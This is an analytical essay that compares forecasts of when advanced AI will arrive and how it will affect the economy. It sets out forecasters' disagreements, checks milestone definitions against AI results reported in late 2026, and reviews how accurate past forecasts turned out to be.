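A forecast of economic growth combines a forecast about AI with one about how the economy will respond to it. An economist who predicts 2% growth may doubt that AI will improve much, or may expect it to improve enormously but have little economic effect. The Forecasting Research Institute and economists from the Chicago Fed, Yale, Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania designed *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) to tell these views apart. The study, NBER working paper 35046, covers economists, people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, superforecasters and the public.

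Participants first forecast how far AI would advance. They then forecast growth, productivity, employment and inequality on the assumption that a given level of progress had occurred. The second set of answers holds AI's abilities fixed, so differences between them must come from beliefs about the economy. The researchers could then split the total variance, a standard measure of how spread out forecasts are, into two parts:

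total variance = average variance within each AI scenario + variance between the scenarios' averages

Suppose an economist gives slow, moderate and rapid AI progress probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, and expects average growth of 2%, 2.5% and 4% in the three cases. Within each case, the standard deviation of growth is one percentage point, so the variance is 1. The variance between the three averages is about 0.5. If the economist learned which case would occur, about two thirds of the total variance in growth would remain.

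Two well-known economic forecasts used the same formula but reached very different results because their inputs differed. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel from the same year. Both estimate AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving per task. Acemoglu calculated a gain of at most 0.66% over ten years, while Aghion and Bunel's median estimate was 0.68 percentage points per year, about ten times as much.

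Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects the economy to respond slowly even to dramatic advances in AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said he took recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) seriously, but that nothing a company could achieve in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically as people adapt.

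### Erdil, Kokotajlo, Christiano and Patel

In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast and essays featured several people who had thought carefully about nearly the same milestone. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed it with Kokotajlo in the episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, gave his forecast in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke for himself.

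| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Christiano | AI much better than humans at almost everything | About one in three by November 2027, if development doesn't slow |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

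Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree less than their medians suggest. Erdil's 20% is odds of one to four and Kokotajlo's odds are slightly better than even, a difference of a little over four times. Evidence four times as likely in Kokotajlo's version of the future as in Erdil's would bring Erdil to about 50%. Yet Kokotajlo's median is before 2029 and Erdil's is 2040. Part of that gap arises because Erdil's milestone, full automation, requires more than Kokotajlo's, which is outperforming experts. The rest arises because Erdil spreads the remaining probability over many years, so a moderate change in the chance of an early explosion moves his median a long way. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much the two agreed. Kokotajlo and Erdil both thought the chance was high enough that the world needed a plan.

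Christiano gave a one-in-three chance for the first year, not a median. If the chance in the second year were the same, the combined chance would be 56% by November 2028, close to Kokotajlo's forecast. Christiano's figure assumes that companies don't slow down, whereas Erdil stated no condition for his 2040 forecast.

Patel and Erdil have both moved their dates much earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. In 2025, Erdil's position was that "AGI will take another 3 decades", according to a chapter title in an earlier interview with Patel. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Erdil expected transformative AI in 30 to 35 years or more, while Matthew Barnett, who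 also worked at Epoch AI, expected it in 10 to 15. If these milestones are close enough to full automation to compare, Erdil's date has moved at least 15 years earlier in less than two years.

### Does AI research speed itself up?

Erdil says he differs from Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly in how much they believe in a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, an AI company has a fixed amount of computing power and roughly fixed real-world data. Better AI uses both more efficiently, which produces still better AI, and the loop continues until perhaps ten years of progress have happened in six months.

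Whether the loop accelerates or dies out depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. The parameter *r* is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. If *r* is above 1, better software adds more than enough research effort to offset the growing difficulty, so each doubling arrives sooner than the last. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer. A small disagreement about *r* can therefore lead to very different forecasts for 2029.

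People who believe in the loop can cite evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed and thought AI was the main reason. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic presents data showing that AI is speeding up its work, but says full recursive self-improvement is not inevitable. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. He expects, with some uncertainty, that progress will then accelerate a great deal, and he thinks current weaknesses, such as AI's need for huge amounts of data, would disappear fairly quickly.

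Erdil's best reply is that none of this tests a software-only singularity. Anthropic's computing power was still growing while METR measured the acceleration, so the report can't show how long the loop would run on a fixed amount of computing power. Erdil considers the evidence too weak for high confidence and gives the scenario a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years.

### Do skills transfer to messy tasks?

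Even very fast AI research might produce systems that excel only where success is easy to measure. Patel used to stress this problem, and still says that AI is worse than people at almost everything. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) points out that GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but can't do his video editor's job.

Patel nevertheless thinks that measurable progress in AI research will lead to general ability. Researchers have broad measures of progress, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods invented for narrow purposes have also proved widely useful. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also proved good at generating text and images. They first tested reasoning models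 on school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them in many fields. GPT-6 is still narrow compared with a person, but it is better than GPT-3 at nearly everything. Patel expects automated researchers to make that much progress in one year.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replies that someone has to define the measures first. Wu thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning a vague goal, such as good management, into a score that an AI can't cheat. Another reader, who uses AI every day in an ordinary job, told Patel that he saw nothing like the progress described. Erdil's older argument was similar. He thought acting independently toward a goal was a much harder problem than specialized skill, so success in mathematics or programming would be little evidence of how close full automation was.

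Patel's examples show that improvements transfer, but not that they transfer completely. The video editor still has a job after several years of reasoning models and several generations of GPT. Sceptics have to explain why improvements that have spread so widely would not reach the remaining tasks, and they usually cite a lack of data.

### Is data from outside computing a bottleneck?

Tadepalli doubted that superhuman AI research would soon lead to general expertise, because data on other professions is scarce. The problem is worse if AI has to learn by working in hospitals, courts and factories, because those places run at human speed however fast the AI is.

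Patel agrees that data matters and has helped measure how much. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data from 2019 to 2026 with model designs from the same years, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to create synthetic examples. These researchers knew about machine learning and needed no expertise in medicine or law, so an AI that could replace them could improve the data too.

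The finding supports both sides. If data has contributed more than design, a shortage of the right data would be a serious obstacle. Better filtering can find useful medical writing on the internet, but it can't recover a surgeon's judgment that nobody recorded. The shortage would matter less if AI could learn from fewer examples. One of Patel's proposed measures, how quickly a model learns a new game, tests that ability.

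Erdil and Kokotajlo ended their discussion with predictions for 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the main online store for computer games, and control robots that do simple chores such as folding laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. If Erdil's predictions came true, that would be impressive evidence of transfer, but it would not by itself show that Kokotajlo was right, since Erdil still expects full automation in 2040.

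## The definitions and earlier forecasts checked against the AI of late 2026

By December 2026, AI had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics but still fell short of professionals on most of the freelance projects researchers gave it. None of the milestones in these forecasts had clearly arrived, though AI met several of the individual requirements in their definitions. In the table, "not shown" means no public demonstration is known, which is a weaker claim than saying AI failed.

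| Milestone | Requirement | Met in December 2026? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | Smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields | In mathematics; not shown in most fields | AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
| Powerful AI | Does anything a remote worker can, better than the best people | No | The best model matches a professional on 41.3% of freelance projects |
| Powerful AI | Works alone for days or weeks | For days, on well-defined problems | AI agents worked on one mathematics problem for 88 hours |
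| Powerful AI | Controls robots and laboratory tools by computer | Partly | AI has designed working electronic devices, but robotics is less advanced |
| Powerful AI | Runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Speed yes; millions not shown on one project | Up to 10,000 agents ran at once |
| Powerful AI | Copies can work together | Yes | The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages |
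| Weakly general AI | Adversarial Turing test | Not shown | The contest named in the rules last ran in 2019 |
| Weakly general AI | 90% on ambiguous pronouns | Almost certainly | Leading models get 96% to 98% on easy questions chosen to trip them up |
| Weakly general AI | 600 on SAT mathematics | Almost certainly | AI scores 94% on far harder problems |
| Weakly general AI | Explores all of *Montezuma's Revenge* | Not shown by one unified system | A forecast tracker still listed the milestone as pending in September 2026 |
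| General AI | Two-hour Turing test with images and audio | Not shown | Models still make mistakes on easy picture questions |
| General AI | Assembles a model car | Not shown | Robots that fold laundry at human speed are still a forecast for 2027 |
| General AI | 90% on a knowledge test, and 75% in each subject | Average probably; every subject unclear | One faulty answer key could cause a failure |
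| General AI | 90% on interview-level programming | Probably | AI solved 53% of much harder contest problems by the end of 2025 |
| HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | No | AI falls short on 58.7% of freelance projects |
| FAOL | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | No | Many occupations need physical skills that robots lack |
| Transformative AI | Growth of 20% to 30% a year | No | Building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3% in total |

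AI met the intellectual requirements first. The requirements it still misses mostly concern reliability, physical work and the economy. One likely reason is that proofs and programs are much easier to check than a year of management or a repaired roof, which makes them easier to train on.

AGI has no row because each source sets its own test for it. In late November 2026, Shane Legg still treated even "Minimal AGI", one of the lower standards, as a future event.

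### Mathematics and science

When Amodei defined powerful AI in 2024, he gave proving unsolved theorems as an example of what it should be able to do. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a proof that the smooth flow of a fluid in three dimensions can break down. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) notes that it had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

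Ten weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers verified the proof within a day. They confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, dozens of them compiled it, and several independently written programs checked the logic. Two of those programs have been formally proved to be unable to accept a false proof.

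The Riemann proof is the more famous result, but it is weaker evidence that AI can work alone. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, while most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Konstantin Kakaes draws this contrast in a Quanta Magazine article, which Torres (2026) summarizes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so it may be years before anyone understands it.

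It is also unclear how much people contributed to the Navier–Stokes proof. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming tools. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release, but that it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Even if the data did help, the agents still had to find and complete a proof that nobody had published.

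Outside mathematics, the evidence consists mostly of examples that companies chose to publicize. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in testing before their November release, the models solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes a general-purpose model designing new proteins, which usually requires specialized AI. For each of the five targets tried, laboratory tests found evidence that some of the designs attached to it. UA.News reports that about 11% of the designs worked and that specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

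Amodei's definition requires AI to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. A laureate in physics or chemistry might be proud of some of these results, but a handful of successes isn't enough to judge how AI would do on the problems that companies didn't mention. Nobody has a test for being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in biology. Mathematics is the only field where the results are good enough that the lack of a test hardly matters.

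### Working alone and in large numbers

The Navier–Stokes project also tested three other parts of Amodei's definition. On September 1, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six open Millennium problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. The number of agents grew from about 100 to as many as 10,000, and after about 88 hours they had solved one problem. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

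The Navier–Stokes part of the project produced about 130 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) in 88 hours, according to OpenAI's figures. That is about 410,000 tokens a second. If all 10,000 agents worked on this problem the whole time, each averaged about 41 tokens, or 30 words, a second, and more if fewer did. People speak at two or three words a second, so the agents were at least 10 times as fast, as Amodei's definition requires.

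Cost may limit the number of copies. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, and at that price 130 billion tokens would cost $5.2 million. That agrees with The Pioneer's report that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing. Four days of work by a hundred times as many agents, or up to a million, would cost about $520 million. A company might pay that for a very valuable result, but not for routine research. It could more easily afford to run millions of copies on separate tasks for customers, because the customers would cover the cost.

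The project's agents meet the requirement to work alone for days, at least in mathematics, where the goal is exact and they can test their own steps. But the definition covers any task that a smart employee could do alone, and many of those have vaguer goals. For example, an employee who spends three weeks reorganizing a department has no tool that can check each step the way Lean checks a proof.

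### Freelance projects and easy questions

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a better test of ordinary work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

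This result is the clearest evidence that powerful AI has not arrived. Amodei's definition requires AI to do a remote worker's tasks with more skill than the most capable humans, while the index measures only whether AI matches the professional who did the job. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is even further off, since it also covers physical tasks.

But AI is improving so quickly that the result could soon be out of date. In just over a year, AI went from about 1 success for every 39 failures to about 27 for every 39, a 27-fold increase in the odds of success. If the odds kept growing at that rate, AI would match professionals on 90% of projects by about September 2027 and on 99% by about June 2028. However, two scores are too few to establish a trend, and the last few projects may be hard for different reasons than the earlier ones.

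AI can also fail at things that are easy for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right over repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

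The exam exaggerates how often AI makes such mistakes, because its starting questions were limited to ones that at least one of five earlier models had gotten wrong. But even a small error rate matters in long projects. An AI that gets each step right 97% of the time and can't correct its mistakes has about a 5% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. The mathematics agents could check their work as they went, but an agent that misreads a floor plan may not discover the mistake until after construction.

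### The Metaculus tests

AI can almost certainly pass the written tests for weakly general AI. By September 2026 it had scored 94% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, so it should easily score 600 on the SAT. The remaining obstacles are the Turing test, the video game and the rule that a single system must do everything. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the prediction-tracking website AI Forecast Ledger, still listed weakly general AI as pending in early September.

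The Turing test for general AI is probably much harder than the one for weakly general AI, because judges can show pictures and have two hours to find a weakness. A judge who had read *Humanity's First Exam* would know what to ask. An AI that answers 97% of such questions correctly has a 54% chance of getting 20 in a row right, although the human contestant may also make mistakes.

AI seems furthest from meeting the model car requirement. Anthropic reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" for its November models, but these evaluations test an AI's ability to direct robots, and nobody has announced a system that can assemble a detailed model from written instructions. Even Ege Erdil's prediction about robots in 2027 covers only simple chores, and fitting together the small parts of a 1:8 Ferrari takes more precision than folding a shirt.

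Full automation of labor (FAOL) has the same problem on a larger scale, since it also covers surgeons, plumbers and other manual workers. Its definition requires only that machines "could be built" to do each job, so it could be met before anyone builds them. But no system has shown the combination of dexterity and judgment that the manual jobs need, and judging by the Remote Labor Index, AI still can't do many office jobs either.

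### Growth and employment

AI in late 2026 is furthest from the threshold for transformative AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. These are one-time increases, whereas Cotra's threshold is growth of 20% to 30% every year. They also come from spending on AI, not from what it can do. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

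Employment data support much the same conclusion. HRD America reported that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million workers. The bank also estimated that data center construction employed 319,000 more people than its trend predicted, so AI may have created more jobs than companies have openly cut because of it. Neither number is exact, and companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway or replace people without announcing it.

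These figures are evidence that transformative AI has not arrived, but they are weak evidence on whether HLMI or FAOL has, because unemployment could stay at 4% for some time after machines became able to do every job.

### Who expected too little

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. When they predicted an event in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well.

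Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd, higher than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming | Todd, well above average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
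| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

The mistakes get smaller further down the table. Forecasters' dates were more than a year too late for the two benchmarks, about eight months too late for time horizons and at least five months too late for revenue. Forecasters only slightly underestimated how much people use AI at work, and they were right about the economy. A forecaster could therefore greatly underestimate how quickly AI's abilities would improve and still predict its effects accurately.

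Forecasts that extended trends were also too late. Ryan Greenblatt had calculated that AI would have a time horizon of three hours at 80% success at the end of 2026, the same figure most of the panel gave, but AI reached that level in April.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise. When a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated the first rise as equivalent to going from 10% to 12%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

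Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey whose forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were also about right on a test of AI research engineering and fairly close on two others, including one of simple computer tasks, where they expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. Their one large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Respondents expected AI to score higher on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 than Todd later expected by the end of 2026, so forecasters did not all share a bias towards expecting slow progress.

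Earlier forecasts also have a mixed record. After ChatGPT came out, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited the 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged their forecasts for 32 specific tasks "just right" overall. A review published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

### The researchers' forecast for unsolved mathematics

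The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. AI did so in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast. Researchers surveyed in 2023 had been slightly closer, giving a wait of 27 years, or about 2050.

Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given the result only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

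When a median forecast turns out 28 years too late, the probability the forecaster gave to what happened is a better measure of the error than the gap in years. A forecaster who expects a median wait of 30 years, with the same chance of success each year, would give about a 4% chance of success within 21 months. The survey asked about dozens of tasks, so researchers were likely to be badly wrong about one or two even if their forecasts were good overall.

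This miss is more worrying than most because it suggests the 2023 respondents had the order of events wrong. They expected AI to solve such a problem only after reaching HLMI, but it has solved one long before it can do office work or household chores reliably.

HLMI won't necessarily arrive 28 years early too. If researchers put HLMI in 2047 because they thought mathematics would delay it, they should now forecast an earlier date. But physical work could delay it instead, and they may have underestimated how hard that is as much as they overestimated the difficulty of mathematics.

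### The pace of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has scored its *AI 2027* scenario twice. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, Lifland and colleagues estimated the overall pace at 70% to 90%.

At 70% of the scenario's pace, 10 months of its progress would take a little over 14 months. The scenario came out in April 2025 and reaches roughly the level of powerful AI in September 2027, 29 months later. At 90% of that pace, AI would reach the same level in about December 2027, and at 70%, in about September 2028. That range is close to the median of 2028 that Kokotajlo gave for AGI when the scenario came out, so he should have expected slower progress than it describes.

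Individual measures also differ widely from the average pace. Todd points out that the scenario has the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. After METR's investigation, the AI Futures Project calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario reaches five months later. This speedup matters most for the coming year, because it is what makes everything else in the scenario happen so fast. If it stays ahead of the scenario, the overall pace should rise.

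The scenario's writers scored its predictions themselves and had to decide how much each one counts. Scoring a different set of predictions could give a different pace from the same facts.

### Predictions by company leaders

AI Forecast Ledger agrees with Greenblatt that Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by about September 2025 was wrong. In January 2026, Amodei himself wrote only that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code. The result also depends on whose code is counted, since programmers at an AI company probably rely on AI far more than those at a bank or hospital.

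By September 2026, the Ledger had settled five predictions by prominent forecasters, and only one had come true. Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet correctly that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Besides Amodei's, the failed predictions were Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and one about radiologists that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made in 2016.

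The Ledger and Todd use different standards, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Todd's finding that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. The Ledger counts a late prediction as a miss, while Todd measures how late it was. For example, the Ledger reasonably counts Altman's forecast as a miss because the best agent could do 2.5% of freelance projects in October 2025, but a year later the best agent could do 41.3%. The Ledger also chooses the "loudest" predictions, and people who want attention have reason to exaggerate.

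Hinton's case shows how much the choice of test matters. He said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, which is a claim about ability. The Ledger graded it by whether hospitals needed fewer radiologists. They didn't, and the number of US radiologists rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. The increase shows that AI had not replaced radiologists, but it doesn't measure how well AI read scans.

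### What past accuracy implies for later dates

Todd's rule for company leaders, which allows up to three times as long as they predict, may allow too little time for Anthropic's date. In March 2025, "late 2026 or early 2027" was 20 to 25 months away. Tripling that puts the latest date the rule allows between early 2030 and the middle of 2031. But Todd derived the rule from predictions about the next few months, most of them about what AI can do. Powerful AI also requires the reliable everyday work that AI has been slowest to master, and a leader whose prediction about a benchmark is six months too early could be ten years too early about that work.

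The record also makes slow forecasts look worse than they may be. A forecast of 2047 is proved too late if AI reaches the milestone sooner, but nobody can show that it is too early until 2047 has passed. In 2026, the only forecasts of distant dates that anyone can check are those for milestones AI has already reached. Most of Todd's comparisons avoid this problem because they use forecasts of a score on a fixed date, which could have turned out too high or too low.

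Even those comparisons provide less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Scores for mathematics, programming and long tasks all rose largely because progress sped up in 2024. Forecasters who didn't expect this were bound to be wrong about all three, so their errors are closer to one large mistake than to several.

Skill at forecasting ordinary questions may not carry over to very unusual ones, such as when a new kind of technology will arrive. Superforecasters have the best record on world events but were among the worst in Todd's comparison. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI systems now equal or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, and that researchers still need to learn how quickly this skill declines as questions become less ordinary.

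Past results are still useful for comparing two views of AI that led to different predictions. Suppose that in 2024 a reader thought a fast view and a slow view equally likely to be right. Under the fast view, AI had a 30% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2026, and under the slow view, 4%. After September 2026, the reader should consider the fast view 30/4, or 7.5, times as likely as the slow one, which raises its probability from 50% to 88%. If both views had also implied that AI would have almost no effect on GDP by then, the GDP figures would not change those odds. To learn when the economy will grow by 20% a year, the reader would have to find where the two views differ about the economy and wait for evidence on that.

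## How much of the spread comes from definitions

The headline forecasts for advanced AI run from late 2026 to 2116. The table lists them roughly from earliest to latest. Nearly every organization has chosen its own milestone, and the forecasts also differ in when they were made, which statistic they report and what conditions they assume.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date of forecast | Date given | Statistic | Conditions |
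|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's website | Powerful AI | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "We expect" | None stated |
| Greenblatt | Powerful AI | November 2025 | Early 2027 | 6% chance | None stated |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | July 2026 | September 2027 | Median | Someone announces a system that passes |
| Kokotajlo | AC | August 2026 | November 2027 | Median | Development as fast as technically feasible |
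| Christiano | AI much better than humans at almost everything | November 2026 | November 2027 | About one in three | No slowdown |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | November 2026 | End of 2027 | 65% chance | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | November 2026 | During 2027 | More likely than not | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | November 2026 | End of 2027 | 35% to 65% chance | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
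| Amodei | Powerful AI | June 2026 | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | "Likely" | Scaling laws hold |
| Hassabis | AGI | October 2026 | Late 2028 to late 2029 | "Expects" | None stated |
| Halstead | AC | August 2026 | January 2029 | Median | Development as fast as technically feasible |
| Lifland | AC | August 2026 | January 2030 | Median | Development as fast as technically feasible |
| Metaculus | General AI | July 2026 | November 2030 | Median | Announcement, developers' statement or panel vote |
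| Epoch AI's Direct Approach | Transformative AI | 2023 | 2030s | Median | Computing power is the main obstacle |
| Erdil | Full automation | November 2026 | 2040 | Median | None stated |
| Grace and colleagues | HLMI | October 2023 | 2047 | Median | No major disruption to science |
| Cotra | Transformative AI | 2020 | 2052 | Median | People use the AI wherever it is profitable |
| Grace and colleagues | FAOL | October 2023 | 2116 | Median | None stated |

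To measure the effect of any one difference, it helps to find two forecasts that have almost everything else in common.

### Changing the milestone

Even on the same website and with the same definitions, no fixed number of years separates the forecasts for weakly general AI and general AI. In late October 2025, the Metaculus page for the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), showed medians of 17 October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI, a gap of five years and eight months. By July 2026, with the tests unchanged, the first median had moved only six weeks earlier and the second had moved two years and seven months earlier, which narrowed the gap to three years and two months.

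Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecasts put the milestones closer together. His median for an AC was November 2027. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, his medians were November 2028 for TED-AI and December 2028 for an SAR. An SAR should not come after TED-AI, since AI research is one of the things top experts do, but a one-month difference between medians is too small to be meaningful.

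A single forecaster's dates can also differ by a decade, depending on the definition. In June 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gave a 50% chance that AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, expects it to take a median of four more years for AI to become obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, which is close to Anthropic's definition of powerful AI. He expects a median of ten years between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. Adding these medians gives rough dates of 2034, 2038 and 2044, and a newspaper could reasonably report any of them as Alexander's forecast for human-level AI.

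### Changing the forecaster

In the August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, the three authors dated the same milestone in the same month, using the same model and the same condition, and their median dates for an AC still spanned 26 months. They work together and read each other's arguments, so informed people in general probably disagree more.

A disagreement about one input can matter far more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticized the group's earlier model for depending too heavily on whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier than the one before. Changing that input alone could move the forecast date for the AC from 2028 to 2049.

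People also disagree about milestones that leave almost no room for interpretation. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by METR. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Yet all three groups gave similar forecasts, between 3 and 3.5 hours, for the task length AI would reach at that success rate by the end of 2026, eight months later. Their medians for eight hours differ by up to nine years, even though that is less than one and a half doublings further.

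Sarma and colleagues cite a similar result for mathematics. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. The event is clearly defined, so a vague definition can't explain the gap.

Anthropic's implied 50% and Greenblatt's 6% also concern the same milestone, but comparing them is less reliable. The 50% was Greenblatt's guess at Anthropic's view, and Anthropic may have meant something weaker than what he tested.

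### Changing the statistic or the conditions

The August forecasts for an AC also show how a forecaster's own uncertainty differs from disagreement between forecasters.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 3 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 |
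| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 43 |

Each column shows how much the three forecasters disagree, and each row shows how unsure one of them is. Each person's range is wider than the 26 months between the medians, and Lifland's is 20 times as wide. The 10% dates are within five months of one another, while the 90% dates are 40 years apart. An article that compared Kokotajlo's 10% date with Lifland's 90% date would report a disagreement of almost 44 years, most of which would be Lifland's uncertainty about his own forecast.

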